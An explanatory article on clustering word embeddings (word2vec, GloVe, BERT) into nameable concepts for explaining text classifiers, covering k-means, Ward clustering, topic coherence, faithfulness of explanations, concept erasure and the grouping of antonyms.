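# Building readable concepts from word embeddings to explain text models

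## What is a word embedding, and how can it yield a concept?

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. For example, the words nearest to "superb" may well include "brilliant", "masterful" and "wonderful", which an English reader immediately recognizes as words of praise.

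Researchers use lists of this kind to explain text classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label through a long series of arithmetic operations on vectors, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision from those numbers. People can understand a reason like "This review contains many words of praise", but it is harder to determine whether that was the classifier's reason.

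### Meaning from neighbouring words

Programs used to store each word as an arbitrary whole number. Comparing these numbers shows whether two words are identical, but not whether they are similar. As Smith (2020) explains in *Contextual Word Representations*, this prevents a program from applying what it has learned about one word to similar words. For example, it could learn from a thousand labelled reviews that "delightful" goes with high ratings and still have no information about "charming".

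The remedy relies on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Smith traces it to the linguist J. R. Firth's writing in 1957. People rely on it all the time. For example, someone who hears that a friend ate a strawberry blicket for dessert has a fair idea of what a blicket is.

The simplest way to apply the hypothesis is to count neighbouring words. Smith takes three words from a science news story, "astronomers", "bodies" and "objects", and counts which words appear within two positions of each. Each word's vector has a slot for every neighbouring word, filled with that neighbour's count. "Bodies" and "objects" both occur near "these" and "are", while "bodies" and "astronomers" have no neighbours in common. One article is a very small sample, but the counts already put "bodies" closer to "objects" than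 to "astronomers".

In 2013, a team at Google published word2vec, which learns word vectors by prediction instead of counting. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. One averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. The other, skip-gram, uses the middle word to predict its neighbours.

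Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, one for its role as the middle word and one for its role as a neighbour. Write a(w) for the first and b(w) for the second. The program moves through the training text word by word. At each word w it computes how probable every word o in the vocabulary is as a neighbour:

p(o | w) = exp(b(o) · a(w)) / Σ exp(b(x) · a(w)), with the sum running over all words x in the vocabulary.

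The dot in b(o) · a(w) is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors slot by slot and adds up the results. A large dot product means a high probability. The program then adjusts the vectors slightly to make the actual neighbours more probable, and moves on. After billions of words, it keeps the vectors a(w) as the embedding.

Similar words get similar vectors even though the training procedure makes no reference to meaning. Only a(w) represents the middle word in the formula, so if "superb" and "brilliant" appear among the same words, the same vector gives the best predictions for both, and training moves them towards the same place. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) accordingly interpret a word's vector as a representation of the contexts in which the word appears. Closeness therefore measures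 how similarly words are used, which usually goes with similarity of meaning but is not the same thing.

The same paper made the method fast enough for very large texts. The sum in the formula covers the whole vocabulary, often between a hundred thousand and ten million words, and the program would have to compute it at every step. Negative sampling avoids this by training the program to tell a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random, 5 to 20 for a small training text and 2 to 5 for a large one. The team also discarded many occurrences of very common words, because "the" is a less informative neighbour of "France" than "Paris" is.

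### Measuring closeness

To group nearby words one needs a measure of nearness. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that "superb" has the vector (3, 4), "brilliant" (4, 3) and "gravel" (4, −3). Each has length 5. For "superb" and "brilliant", the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. For "superb" and "gravel", the dot product is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so the similarity is 0. If "superb" had the vector (6, 8) instead, neither similarity would change, because only direction counts. This is useful for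 count vectors, where a word that occurs twice as often alongside the same words has numbers about twice as large. In Smith's news story, the similarity of "bodies" to "objects" is 0.306, and that of "astronomers" to "objects" is 0.134.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues used analogies to test how much meaning such vectors capture. For example, they took the vector of "biggest", subtracted "big", added "small", and checked whether the nearest word was "smallest". On questions about meaning, such as which country a capital belongs to, skip-gram got 55 per cent right and the averaging version 24 per cent, with the same training text and 640 dimensions. Even allowing for the strict scoring, which counted synonyms of the right answer as mistakes, these early vectors were a rough guide to meaning.

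### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Word2vec gives "plant" the same vector in a sentence about gardening as in one about car manufacturing. Embeddings of this kind are called static, and GloVe, a method from Stanford University, also produces them. A static vector has to represent all of a word's meanings, which is difficult for a word like "get". Smith notes that WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by experts, lists more than thirty senses for it.

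A contextual representation is the vector that a language model computes for a word in a particular sentence. ELMo in 2018 and Google's BERT soon after made these vectors standard. Both models start with one fixed vector per word and adjust it using the surrounding words, so "plant" gets a different vector in a gardening column than in the business pages.

The transformation happens in layers. A neural network is a function that turns vectors into other vectors, with adjustable numbers inside it that training sets, and a layer is one stage of that function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the stages for the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer takes the current vector h of each word and performs two additions:

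h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from other words in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each word's vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps on the result. One occurrence of "plant" therefore has a different vector at every layer, so the phrase "the model's vector for plant" is incomplete unless the sentence and the layer are specified. The first layer still gets its input from a table of static vectors, one per entry.

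A classifier built on such a network consists of an encoder h, which turns the text x into a vector, and the classifier proper, c, which turns that vector into the label ŷ. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, write this as ŷ = c(h(x)). An explanation can refer to the words in x or to the vector h(x).

### From a cluster to a concept

A cluster is a group of words, or of word occurrences, that an algorithm puts together because their vectors are close. The idea predates neural embeddings. A 1992 algorithm by Peter Brown and colleagues grouped words by the contexts they shared. Smith shows that, on 56 million tweets, this algorithm groups words with similar meanings, as well as the many spellings of one word, and calls the result "surprisingly interpretable".

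A concept is a property or theme that a person can recognise and name, such as acting or praise. Barez and colleagues define the term more broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any description in human language, though "words of praise" is among their examples. Only concepts that can be named are useful for explaining a decision to someone. A cluster of words is a possible concept, but some clusters have no nameable theme. "Superb, brilliant, masterful" has an obvious name, while "Tuesday, nevertheless, eleven" would not be a concept even if its vectors lay close enough together to form a cluster. Researchers call a cluster of contextual representations from inside a model a latent concept. They use "concept" a little loosely here, since the term applies before anyone has tried to say what the members have in common.

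A reader can learn more from a list of related words than from a raw word vector or a score for each word. The vector is unreadable because the meaning is spread over all its dimensions, and no single dimension can be interpreted by itself. Attribution is a stronger alternative, which gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Suppose a classifier labels the review "A superb cast wasted on a dreary script" as negative, and "dreary" gets the highest score. The reader now knows which word mattered but has to guess why. The classifier may have reacted to the word's tone, in which case "tedious" might have had the same effect, or to something peculiar to "dreary" in its training data. The list "dreary, tedious, dull, lifeless" suggests that the tone mattered, and this explanation also covers reviews that don't contain "dreary". Lists also give the reader less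 to go through, because a few dozen themes are manageable but separate scores for tens of thousands of words are not.

Using a list of words makes an explanation more general, but it also commits the explanation to claims about words that were not in the text, and these may be wrong. A list also leaves out how a word is used in its sentence. In Smith's example, "the most delightful part of seeing this movie was the popcorn", matching against any list of praise words that includes "delightful" will count the sentence as a compliment to the film.

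Clusters have three quite different uses, and only two of them say anything about a model:

- **Describing a body of text.** An analyst groups the vocabulary of ten thousand hotel reviews and finds that guests write more about cleanliness than about price. The finding concerns the guests. It would stand even if no classifier existed.
- **Building a classifier.** A programmer counts how many words from each cluster a text contains and trains a classifier on those counts alone. The claim is that the classifier decides by the named themes, since it receives nothing else. Barez and colleagues describe a relative of this design, the concept bottleneck model, which forces the computation through a set of concepts that people have chosen beforehand. Its accuracy suffers when the set leaves out something that matters.
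- **Explaining a classifier that already exists.** This is a post hoc explanation. The network may never have received the clusters in any form, and the explanation claims that it nevertheless treats the words in a cluster alike. The clusters may even come from word2vec vectors trained on newspaper text, while the classifier learned from film reviews.

A cluster of praise words in a set of reviews is good evidence about how reviewers write, but it is easy to mistake this description of the reviews for an explanation of a classifier. Showing that the classifier relies on praise requires evidence from the classifier.

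### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Researchers already had two words for this difference, plausibility and faithfulness, but often conflated them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called for keeping them apart. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think plausibility without faithfulness may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a persuasive explanation of it for the model's real reasoning.

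Checking whether explanations make people better at their work also doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they do better with the system than without it, although every explanation it gives is false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

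The warning applies especially to word clusters. Researchers favour clusters that people can read, so a cluster's plausibility is almost no evidence of its faithfulness. The warning also applies to classifiers built from clusters. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same tests as a post hoc explanation.

They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than requiring perfection, because every explanation simplifies and so fails in some cases. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others.

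A recent proposal turns the degree into a number. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An observer (in their experiments, another language model) predicts the answers to slightly altered questions, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

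(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, the score is 0.10/0.40, or 25 per cent. Across 18 language models that explained their own answers in prose, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The test would suit word lists equally well. It would measure whether knowing that a classifier supposedly responds to "words of praise" helps people predict its next decision.

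### Taking a concept away

Removing a concept is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. If the model does, its output should change. The concept can be removed from either the text or the vectors.

The first method is to delete the concept's words and compare the classifier's output before and after. For example, "A superb film with a brilliant cast" becomes "A film with a cast". Jacovi and Goldberg describe this method as erasure, along with the reverse, which is to keep only the supposedly important words and check whether the prediction stays the same. Deletion requires no access to the model's internals, but it can leave a text that nobody would write, and the classifier may then be reacting to the unnatural wording rather than to the concept's absence.

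The second way leaves the text alone and changes the vector h that the model has computed from it. It needs a direction v that stands for the concept. One can get such a direction by training a simple linear classifier to separate the vectors of positive texts from those of negative texts; its weights point from one group towards the other. A direction that separates examples of a concept from other examples is known as a concept activation vector, or CAV. With v scaled to length 1, the formula for removal is

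h − (h · v)v

The dot product h · v measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h · v = 3, the part to subtract is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and the result is (0, 4). The first coordinate, which carried the concept, is now zero, and the second is unchanged. In a real model, v spans hundreds of coordinates, but the calculation is the same.

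Subtracting one direction may not be enough to remove a property. *Null It Out* (2020) reports that a new linear classifier can often still recover the property from the altered vectors, because several directions each carry part of it. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, finds a direction, removes it, trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection can work about as well. In its experiments on gender, a single projection matched the result of 35 repeated ones and changed the neighbourhoods of randomly chosen words less. The repeated method did better on one test of biased word associations, so the choice between them is not entirely settled.

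Elazar and colleagues applied the repeated method to BERT to find out which grammatical information it used to predict words. The words were visible to the model, and it got 94 per cent of them right. Removing the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) meant deleting 264 directions, and accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Any large deletion does some harm, so they also tried removing 264 random directions, which left accuracy at 90 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the grammatical information, not from the number of directions removed.

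The outcome was different for phrase boundaries. Using BERT's vectors, a simple classifier was right 85 per cent of the time about whether a word began a phrase, against 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, so a concept can be present in a model's vectors without affecting the output at that point. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a model may hold the same information in a second form that the removal did not touch, as Barez and colleagues caution.

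## How are words grouped by meaning?

An embedding gives every word a position but doesn't divide the words into groups, so a clustering algorithm has to do that. The two standard choices are k-means, which sorts all the words into a fixed number of groups, and agglomerative clustering, which starts with each word as its own group and repeatedly merges groups.

### K-means

K-means needs a number of clusters, K, and K starting points called centres. It then repeats two steps:

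1. Assign every word to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of its words' vectors.

It stops when no word changes cluster.

This example uses six words with invented two-dimensional vectors, sets K to 2, and starts the centres at "doctor" and "nurse". This is a poor start, because both words belong to medicine. The table gives the squared distance from each word to each centre.

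| Word | Vector | Pass 1: to (4, 1) | Pass 1: to (5, 1) | Pass 2: to (2.4, 3.4) | Pass 2: to (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | (4, 1) | 0 | 1 | 8.32 | 1 |
| nurse | (5, 1) | 1 | 0 | 12.52 | 0 |
| clinic | (4, 2) | 1 | 2 | 4.52 | 2 |
| goal | (1, 4) | 18 | 25 | 2.32 | 25 |
| match | (1, 5) | 25 | 32 | 4.52 | 32 |
| striker | (2, 5) | 20 | 25 | 2.72 | 25 |

In the first pass, "nurse" is alone in its group, because the other five words are all closer to "doctor". The average of those five is (2.4, 3.4), so the first centre moves there, well away from the medical words. In the second pass, "doctor" and "clinic" are closer to the centre at "nurse" and join it, leaving only the football words in the other group. The centres move to (4.33, 1.33) for medicine and (1.33, 4.67) for football. The third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

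What k-means tries to make small is the sum of squared distances from the words to their centres:

J = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖², where c(x) is the centre of the cluster that contains x.

J fell from 22.4 after the first pass to 2.67 after the second. Neither step can increase J, because step 1 assigns each point to its nearest centre and step 2 moves each centre to the average of its points, which minimises the sum of squared distances. The algorithm therefore always stops, but it may stop at a mediocre grouping, and different starting centres may give a different result. Users usually run it several times or spread out the starting centres.

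Repeating a clustering also shows how much its groups depend on chance. *Measuring the Semantic Structure and Evolution of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) clustered word2vec vectors ten times for each of its terms, using a procedure that repeatedly subdivides clusters. The group around "chemtrails" had a stability score of 0.90, and the group around "sandy_hook" had a score of 0.95. These scores are based on where the groups lie in the vector space, not on which words they share, so the word lists may vary more than the scores suggest.

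K-means uses straight-line distance rather than cosine similarity. Scaling every vector to length 1 first makes the two measures rank pairs of vectors the same way, because then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a smaller distance means a larger cosine.

### Merging words one pair at a time

Agglomerative clustering starts with every word in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until only one is left. Ward's criterion, from 1963, picks the merge that increases J the least. For clusters of m and n words with centres c and d, the increase is

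mn/(m + n) × ‖c − d‖²

With the six words above, merging "doctor" and "nurse" adds ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the total squared distance between words and their group centres. A few other pairs add the same amount, including "goal" and "match", so suppose the program merges "doctor" with "nurse" and "goal" with "match" first. "Clinic" then joins the medical pair, whose centre is (4.5, 1), adding ⅔ × 1.25 = 0.83, and "striker" joins the football pair, adding the same amount. The last merge, between the medical and football groups, adds 30.17.

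The sequence of merges forms a tree. Undoing the last merge gives the two clusters that k-means found, and undoing the last two gives three clusters, so the user can try any K without rerunning the program. However, a bad early merge is permanent, and the method compares all pairs of words, which means over a billion distances for a vocabulary of 50,000. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that common packages implement the criterion differently, so users should check their software.

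Other merging rules are possible. *Student Development Agent* (2025) trained skip-gram vectors on research abstracts and merged the clusters whose members had the smallest average cosine distance. It set a distance threshold for each task instead of fixing K, to get groups that experts could easily review by hand. The 1992 algorithm by Peter Brown and colleagues merges clusters without using vectors. It picks the merge that loses the least information about which clusters tend to follow which. City names end up in the same cluster, so a program can estimate the probability of "to Shanghai" from "to London" even if "to Shanghai" never appeared in its training text.

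### How many clusters?

K, the number of clusters, determines how broad the groups are. For the six words, K = 1 puts medicine and football together, K = 3 splits one word off from either the medicine or the football group, and K = 6 puts each word in its own group. The lowest possible values of J for K from 1 to 6 are 32.83, 2.67, 1.83, 1.00, 0.50 and 0. More clusters always allow a smaller J, so J alone can't determine which K to use.

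A popular way to choose K is the elbow method, which involves plotting J against K and choosing the K at the bend. The bend at K = 2 is obvious here, but real vocabularies rarely fall into such neat groups. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that the method has hardly any theoretical support and that reviewers should reject conclusions drawn from it. K-means also returns exactly K clusters whether or not the data contain K groups, which Schubert says falsely suggests success.

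The silhouette is an alternative measure calculated for each word. If a is a word's average distance to the other words in its cluster and b is its average distance to the words in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). For "doctor", a is 1 and b is about 4.57, so the silhouette is 0.78, close to the maximum of 1. High values are much harder to get in hundreds of dimensions, where distances become more alike.

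No formula determines how broad a concept should be. With K = 50, an analyst might get one cluster for everything medical, and with K = 500, separate clusters for drugs, diseases and hospital staff. Both could be sensible, so the number of "concepts" in an explanation partly reflects the analyst's choice of K.

### Two hundred clusters from a real vocabulary

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, used k-means to group RoBERTa's static input vectors into 200 clusters. RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT, and its vocabulary has 50,265 entries, many of them word fragments. Grindrod and Grindrod set aside 74 clusters that were very small or consisted of fragments and symbols, and listed 67 others as the clearer examples of grouping by meaning.

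Some of these clusters contain words for one kind of thing, such as "legs, knee, neck, thigh, muscles". Another contains "medications", "pharmaceutical", "chemicals" and "bacteria", which share a subject but do not name the same kind of thing. Other clusters reflect grammar or spelling more than meaning. Several consist of words with the same ending, and colours and flavours form two clusters because capitalised "Chocolate" went to one and lowercase "chocolate" to the other.

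The count of 67 is probably generous, since it includes a cluster of "The, And, It, But, That" and one labelled "Commerce" whose most central words are "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception". Another reader might name the second cluster differently or be unable to name it.

Grindrod and Grindrod therefore added a test that relies less on their own reading. They took published ratings of word properties such as concreteness ("bicycle" scores high and "justice" low) and compared the ratings in each cluster with those in 100,000 random sets of words of the same size. Sixty clusters had a mix of concrete and abstract words that would almost never occur by chance, and 73 had a similarly unlikely result for at least one of the five properties tested.

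This is good evidence that the clusters reflect meaning to some extent, but it doesn't show what to call them. For example, the cluster of medical terms stood out for its ratings on taboo, probably because it includes words like "cancer" and "tumour", but "taboo words" would be a poor name for it.

### Representing a text by its clusters

The simplest numerical description of a text is a bag of words, which has one count for every word in the vocabulary. *N-gram-Based Low-Dimensional Representation for Document Classification* (Lebret and Collobert, 2014) replaces the bag of words with a "bag of semantic concepts", which has one count for every cluster. With the two clusters from the example above, "The doctor and the nurse watched the match" becomes (2, 1), because it has two medical words and one football word.

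The method clusters phrases of up to three words as well as single words, and represents each phrase by the average of its word vectors. This gives "not good" a different position from "good". However, averaging ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same vector. The program can assign a phrase that never occurred in training to the nearest cluster centre, as long as its words have vectors.

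The word vectors came from a skip-gram model trained on about two billion words, mostly from Wikipedia. Lebret and Collobert then trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. On a collection of 2,000 reviews, 100 clusters of words and two-word phrases gave an accuracy of 83.85 per cent, against 83 per cent for a bag-of-words model with 34,360 words. On a larger collection, with 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, 100 clusters that also included three-word phrases gave 88.39 per cent, against 88.58 per cent for a bag of 67,847 words. Without phrases, accuracy on the larger collection was at most 85.54 per cent, even with 300 clusters.

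These figures don't show that counting clusters is enough, because the experiments used something other than plain counts. For each phrase, the program computed a score from the labelled training reviews:

r = log(share of the phrase in positive reviews / share of the phrase in negative reviews)

Each phrase had a score for praise or criticism, and a cluster's value in a review was the score furthest from zero among its phrases in that review. The bag of words used the same type of score, so the comparison was fair. But using 100 clusters simplifies the classifier less than it seems to, because the program still needs a score for every phrase, and a reader who sees only the list of clusters misses much of what determines the classifier's output.

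### Clusters as topics

Clusters of words can also describe what a collection of documents is about. The classical tool for this is a topic model, usually latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) from 2003. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and it estimates both from which words occur together in documents. In *Tired of Topic Models?*, Sia, Dalmia and Mielke (2020) asked whether topics could instead be found by clustering pretrained word embeddings and taking the ten words nearest each cluster's centre.

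Done naively, this produces lists of obscure words. One topic from a collection of online discussions began "vram, vesa, cmos, portable, micron, nubus". The theme is recognisably computer hardware, but most people who discuss hardware never use these words. Sia and colleagues corrected for this in two places, both times using a word's share of all word occurrences in the collection:

tf(w) = occurrences of w / occurrences of all words

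The first correction gives frequent words more weight during clustering, in the average that sets the centre. In the football cluster above, suppose "goal" occurs eight times and "match" and "striker" once each. The centre then moves from (1.33, 4.67) to (1.1, 4.2), close to "goal" at (1, 4). The second correction reorders the 100 words nearest the centre, with the most frequent first. After this reranking, the hardware topic began "drive, hard, card, computer, chip".

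To score the topics, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures whether two words occur together more often than chance would predict. *Reinforcement Learning for Topic Models* (2023) gives the formula, which for a single pair of words is

NPMI(v, w) = log[P(v, w) / (P(v) P(w))] / −log P(v, w)

P(v) is the probability that a document, or a short stretch of text, contains v, and P(v, w) is the probability that it contains both v and w. Suppose "drive" and "disk" each occur in 100 of 1,000 documents. By chance, about 10 documents would contain both. If exactly 10 do, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the score is 0. If 50 do, the score is log(0.05/0.01)/−log(0.05) = 0.54. Words that always occur together score 1, and words that never do score −1. A topic's coherence is the average score over all pairs of its top words.

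Sia and colleagues tested six embeddings on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 messages from online discussion groups, and on about 10,000 Reuters news stories. They formed 20 topics from one part of each collection and measured coherence on the rest. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) recommends measuring coherence on a large outside collection, so that scores from different datasets are comparable. The corrections raised the average coherence of k-means across the embeddings from −0.21 to 0.23 on 20 Newsgroups and from −0.57 to 0.05 on Reuters.

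The best combination on 20 Newsgroups equalled LDA, with both scoring 0.26. The best combination on Reuters scored 0.15, compared with 0.12 for LDA. It used BERT vectors and a Gaussian mixture model, a relative of k-means that gives each word a probability of belonging to each cluster. Each was the best of 48 combinations, though, and k-means averaged 0.05 on Reuters, well below LDA. With embeddings already available, clustering took about ten seconds, compared with a minute for LDA. Clustered embeddings seem able to match a topic model when the embedding suits the collection, but an arbitrary choice may do noticeably worse.

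### Coherence and readability

Coherence is a questionable measure of whether a person can name a cluster. One of the Reuters clusters consists of nine names of months and "friday", and it scores only 0.043. Another, "dlrs, billion, tonnes, marks, francs, barrels, cents, tonne, barrel, tons", obviously contains units and amounts, yet it scores −0.364, the lowest of the 20. NPMI is higher for words that occur in the same documents, whereas embeddings group words that can replace each other. A story about oil mentions barrels but is unlikely to mention francs. Words that can replace each other can also be opposites, such as "rise" and "fall", which share a cluster in the same results.

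Researchers trusted NPMI because a 2014 study found that it agreed with human judgement, but that study predates topic models built on neural networks. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) found that no recent paper on neural topic models had asked people to judge coherence, so it compared the automatic scores with people's ratings and their success at spotting a word that didn't belong. According to *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), the annotators could not meaningfully distinguish the newer models' topics from LDA's, even though recent neural models can get relatively high NPMI scores.

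A coherent topic may still describe the documents poorly. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) tested a clustering model that produced very coherent topics, including one with words like "river", "lake" and "creeks". This topic is easy to name, but few documents are about bodies of water in general.

### How much does each word contribute to a cluster?

The top words of a cluster are often just those nearest its centre or the most frequent ones. Kłopotek, Wierzchoń and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering For Text Embeddings*, derived an exact figure for each word's contribution. They grouped tweets using GloVe vectors. Spectral clustering treats documents as a network whose links are weighted by similarity, computes a few coordinates for each document from that network, and runs k-means on the coordinates. The coordinates have no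 connection to particular words, but Kłopotek and colleagues showed that the result approximates ordinary clustering of the documents' GloVe vectors, in which the words can be recovered.

A document's vector is the weighted average of its word vectors, scaled to length 1, and a cluster's centre μ is the average of its documents. The centre is therefore a weighted sum of word vectors. If g(w) is the vector of word w and impact(w) its total weight in that sum, the contribution of w is

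contribution(w) = impact(w) × (g(w) · μ)

These contributions add up to μ · μ, the squared length of the centre, so each word has a definite share.

Suppose four one-word reviews are "superb", "superb", "brilliant" and "gravel", and the word vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for "superb", (0.8, 0.6) for "brilliant" and (0.8, −0.6) for "gravel". The average of the four vectors, or centre, is (0.7, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.65. Each word contributes its share of the reviews times the dot product of its vector with the centre, which is 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 for "superb", 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for "brilliant" and 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08 for "gravel". "Brilliant" and "gravel" occur equally often, but "brilliant" contributes more than twice as much because it is closer to the other words. The same calculation works for the weighted word clusters of Sia and colleagues, since their centres are also weighted sums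 of word vectors.

A word can contribute a lot to a cluster without being distinctive. In a set of 2,002 tweets that each had one of three hashtags, the top contributors for #puredoctrinesofchrist were "names", "security" and "destroyed". To favour words that distinguish a cluster from the others, Kłopotek and colleagues replaced μ in the formula with the difference between μ and the average of all the cluster centres. The first words on the list were then "divine", "prophet", "god" and "holy".

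The researchers found the contrasting words from Wikipedia-trained GloVe vectors more convincing than those from plain word counts, but the most accurate clustering used word counts. It put 8.9 per cent of the tweets in the wrong group, compared with 16.5 per cent for the best clustering with any GloVe vectors. The researchers suspect this was partly because GloVe's fixed vocabulary lacked about 30 per cent of the words in the tweets.

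### One word, one place

A static embedding gives "match" one vector, so a clustering algorithm can put it in only one group, which in the example is the football words. A program that counts football words will therefore count "match" in "a perfect match of actor and role", and an explanation based on that count will include a sporting theme for a review of a romantic comedy. If "match" mostly means a game in the training text, its vector will mostly reflect that meaning, and rarer meanings will have little effect on it.

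One of the Reuters clusters contains "president, chairman, minister, house, baker, administration, secretary, executive, chief, washington". The stories date from 1987, when James Baker was US Treasury Secretary. Sia and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for "baker" from different contexts into one, so the word had a single position. That position suits the politician's name in this collection but would be wrong for text about people who bake bread.

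Letting a word belong partly to several clusters helps only a little. A Gaussian mixture model could assign "match" 70 per cent to a football cluster and 30 per cent to another, but the percentages would be the same in every sentence. LDA is more flexible because it can list a word under several topics, and which topic applies can vary by document.

Another option is to cluster passages instead of single words. *Efficient and Flexible Topic Modeling using Pretrained Embeddings and Bag of Sentences* (Schneider, 2023) assigns topics to passages of typically one to five sentences, each with its own vector, so "match" is grouped along with the words around it. Because the clusters contain passages, a further step has to find words that describe them. One can also cluster contextual representations of single words, which still separates their senses.

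## Why do good and bad land in the same cluster, and how can they be separated?

Static embeddings often give words with opposite meanings nearly the same position because opposites fit into the same sentences. *Semantic Word Clusters Using Signed Normalized Graph Cuts* (Sedoc, Gallier and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of "today is a great day" and "today is an awful day". Word2vec learns only from neighbouring words, which are practically the same in both sentences, so these sentences contain almost no information for telling "great" from "awful".

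Opposites differ in some of their contexts. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) gives the example of "formal" and "informal". The word "conception" occurs near "formal" and its synonyms but not near "informal", while "rumor" occurs near "informal" and its synonyms but not near "formal". A word like "issue" occurs near both, as well as near many other adjectives. If neighbours like "issue" are much more common than neighbours like "rumor", the vectors for "formal" and "informal" end up close together.

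Similar vectors for "good" and "bad" help a program that labels parts of speech, because the two words have the same grammatical role. But Tang, Wei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sentiment-Specific Word Embedding for Twitter Sentiment Classification*, call the similarity a "disaster" for sentiment analysis, which tries to determine how positive or negative a text is.

Sedoc and colleagues used k-means to group 5,108 words into 750 clusters, then counted how many antonym pairs (words with opposite meanings) from the Microsoft Word thesaurus shared a cluster. They found 286 with word2vec vectors and 220 with GloVe vectors. The thesaurus listed roughly 3,700 such pairs, so k-means separated most of them. However, random assignment to 750 clusters of equal size would have put only about five pairs together.

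### What a mixed cluster does to an explanation

Suppose a cluster contains "good", "bad", "great" and "awful". A program that counts words from this cluster gives "a great film" and "an awful film" the same count, although any competent sentiment classifier gives them opposite labels. From the count, a reader could conclude at most that the review judges the film's quality, which nearly every review does. Averaging the words' effects on the classifier doesn't help, because the effects of "great" and "awful" can cancel out.

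A mixed cluster is also easy to name, for example as "opinions of quality", so a person checking the clusters for readability would probably approve it. Lebret and Collobert's "bag of semantic concepts" avoided the problem by giving every phrase its own score for praise or criticism, based on labelled reviews. If an explanation uses clusters without such scores, the clusters themselves have to separate praise from criticism.

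### Does the embedding contain the difference?

Two vectors can be close together and still differ in a consistent way. Suppose "good" has the vector (5, 1) and "bad" has (5, −1). Their cosine similarity is 24/26, or about 0.92, so a clustering algorithm will probably group them. But the sign of the second coordinate matches each word's sentiment. If this were true of every word, we could sort the whole vocabulary by sentiment using only that coordinate. K-means doesn't do this, because it gives every coordinate equal weight.

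Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, found that real embeddings contain information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms. They trained a classifier to label pairs of words as one or the other from their vectors. With unmodified vectors, its accuracy was 65 to 67 per cent for word2vec and GloVe and 73 per cent for fastText, a later embedding that also uses parts of words.

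They then trained a neural network to transform the vectors into shorter ones, using triples of a word, a synonym and an antonym. Training moved the synonym closer to the word and the antonym further away. With the transformed vectors, the classifier's accuracy rose to between 75 and 88 per cent. No word appeared in both the 65,292 training pairs and the 14,788 test pairs, so the network must have used information in the vectors rather than memorised answers. But the paper doesn't give the proportion of synonyms among the test pairs, so it is hard to know how far 65 per cent is above guessing.

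The network mistakenly put "receive" close to "give" and "ceiling" close to "floor", and it moved "financial" away from "fiscal". Other mistakes are arguably errors in the data, which listed "mother" and "father" as synonyms.

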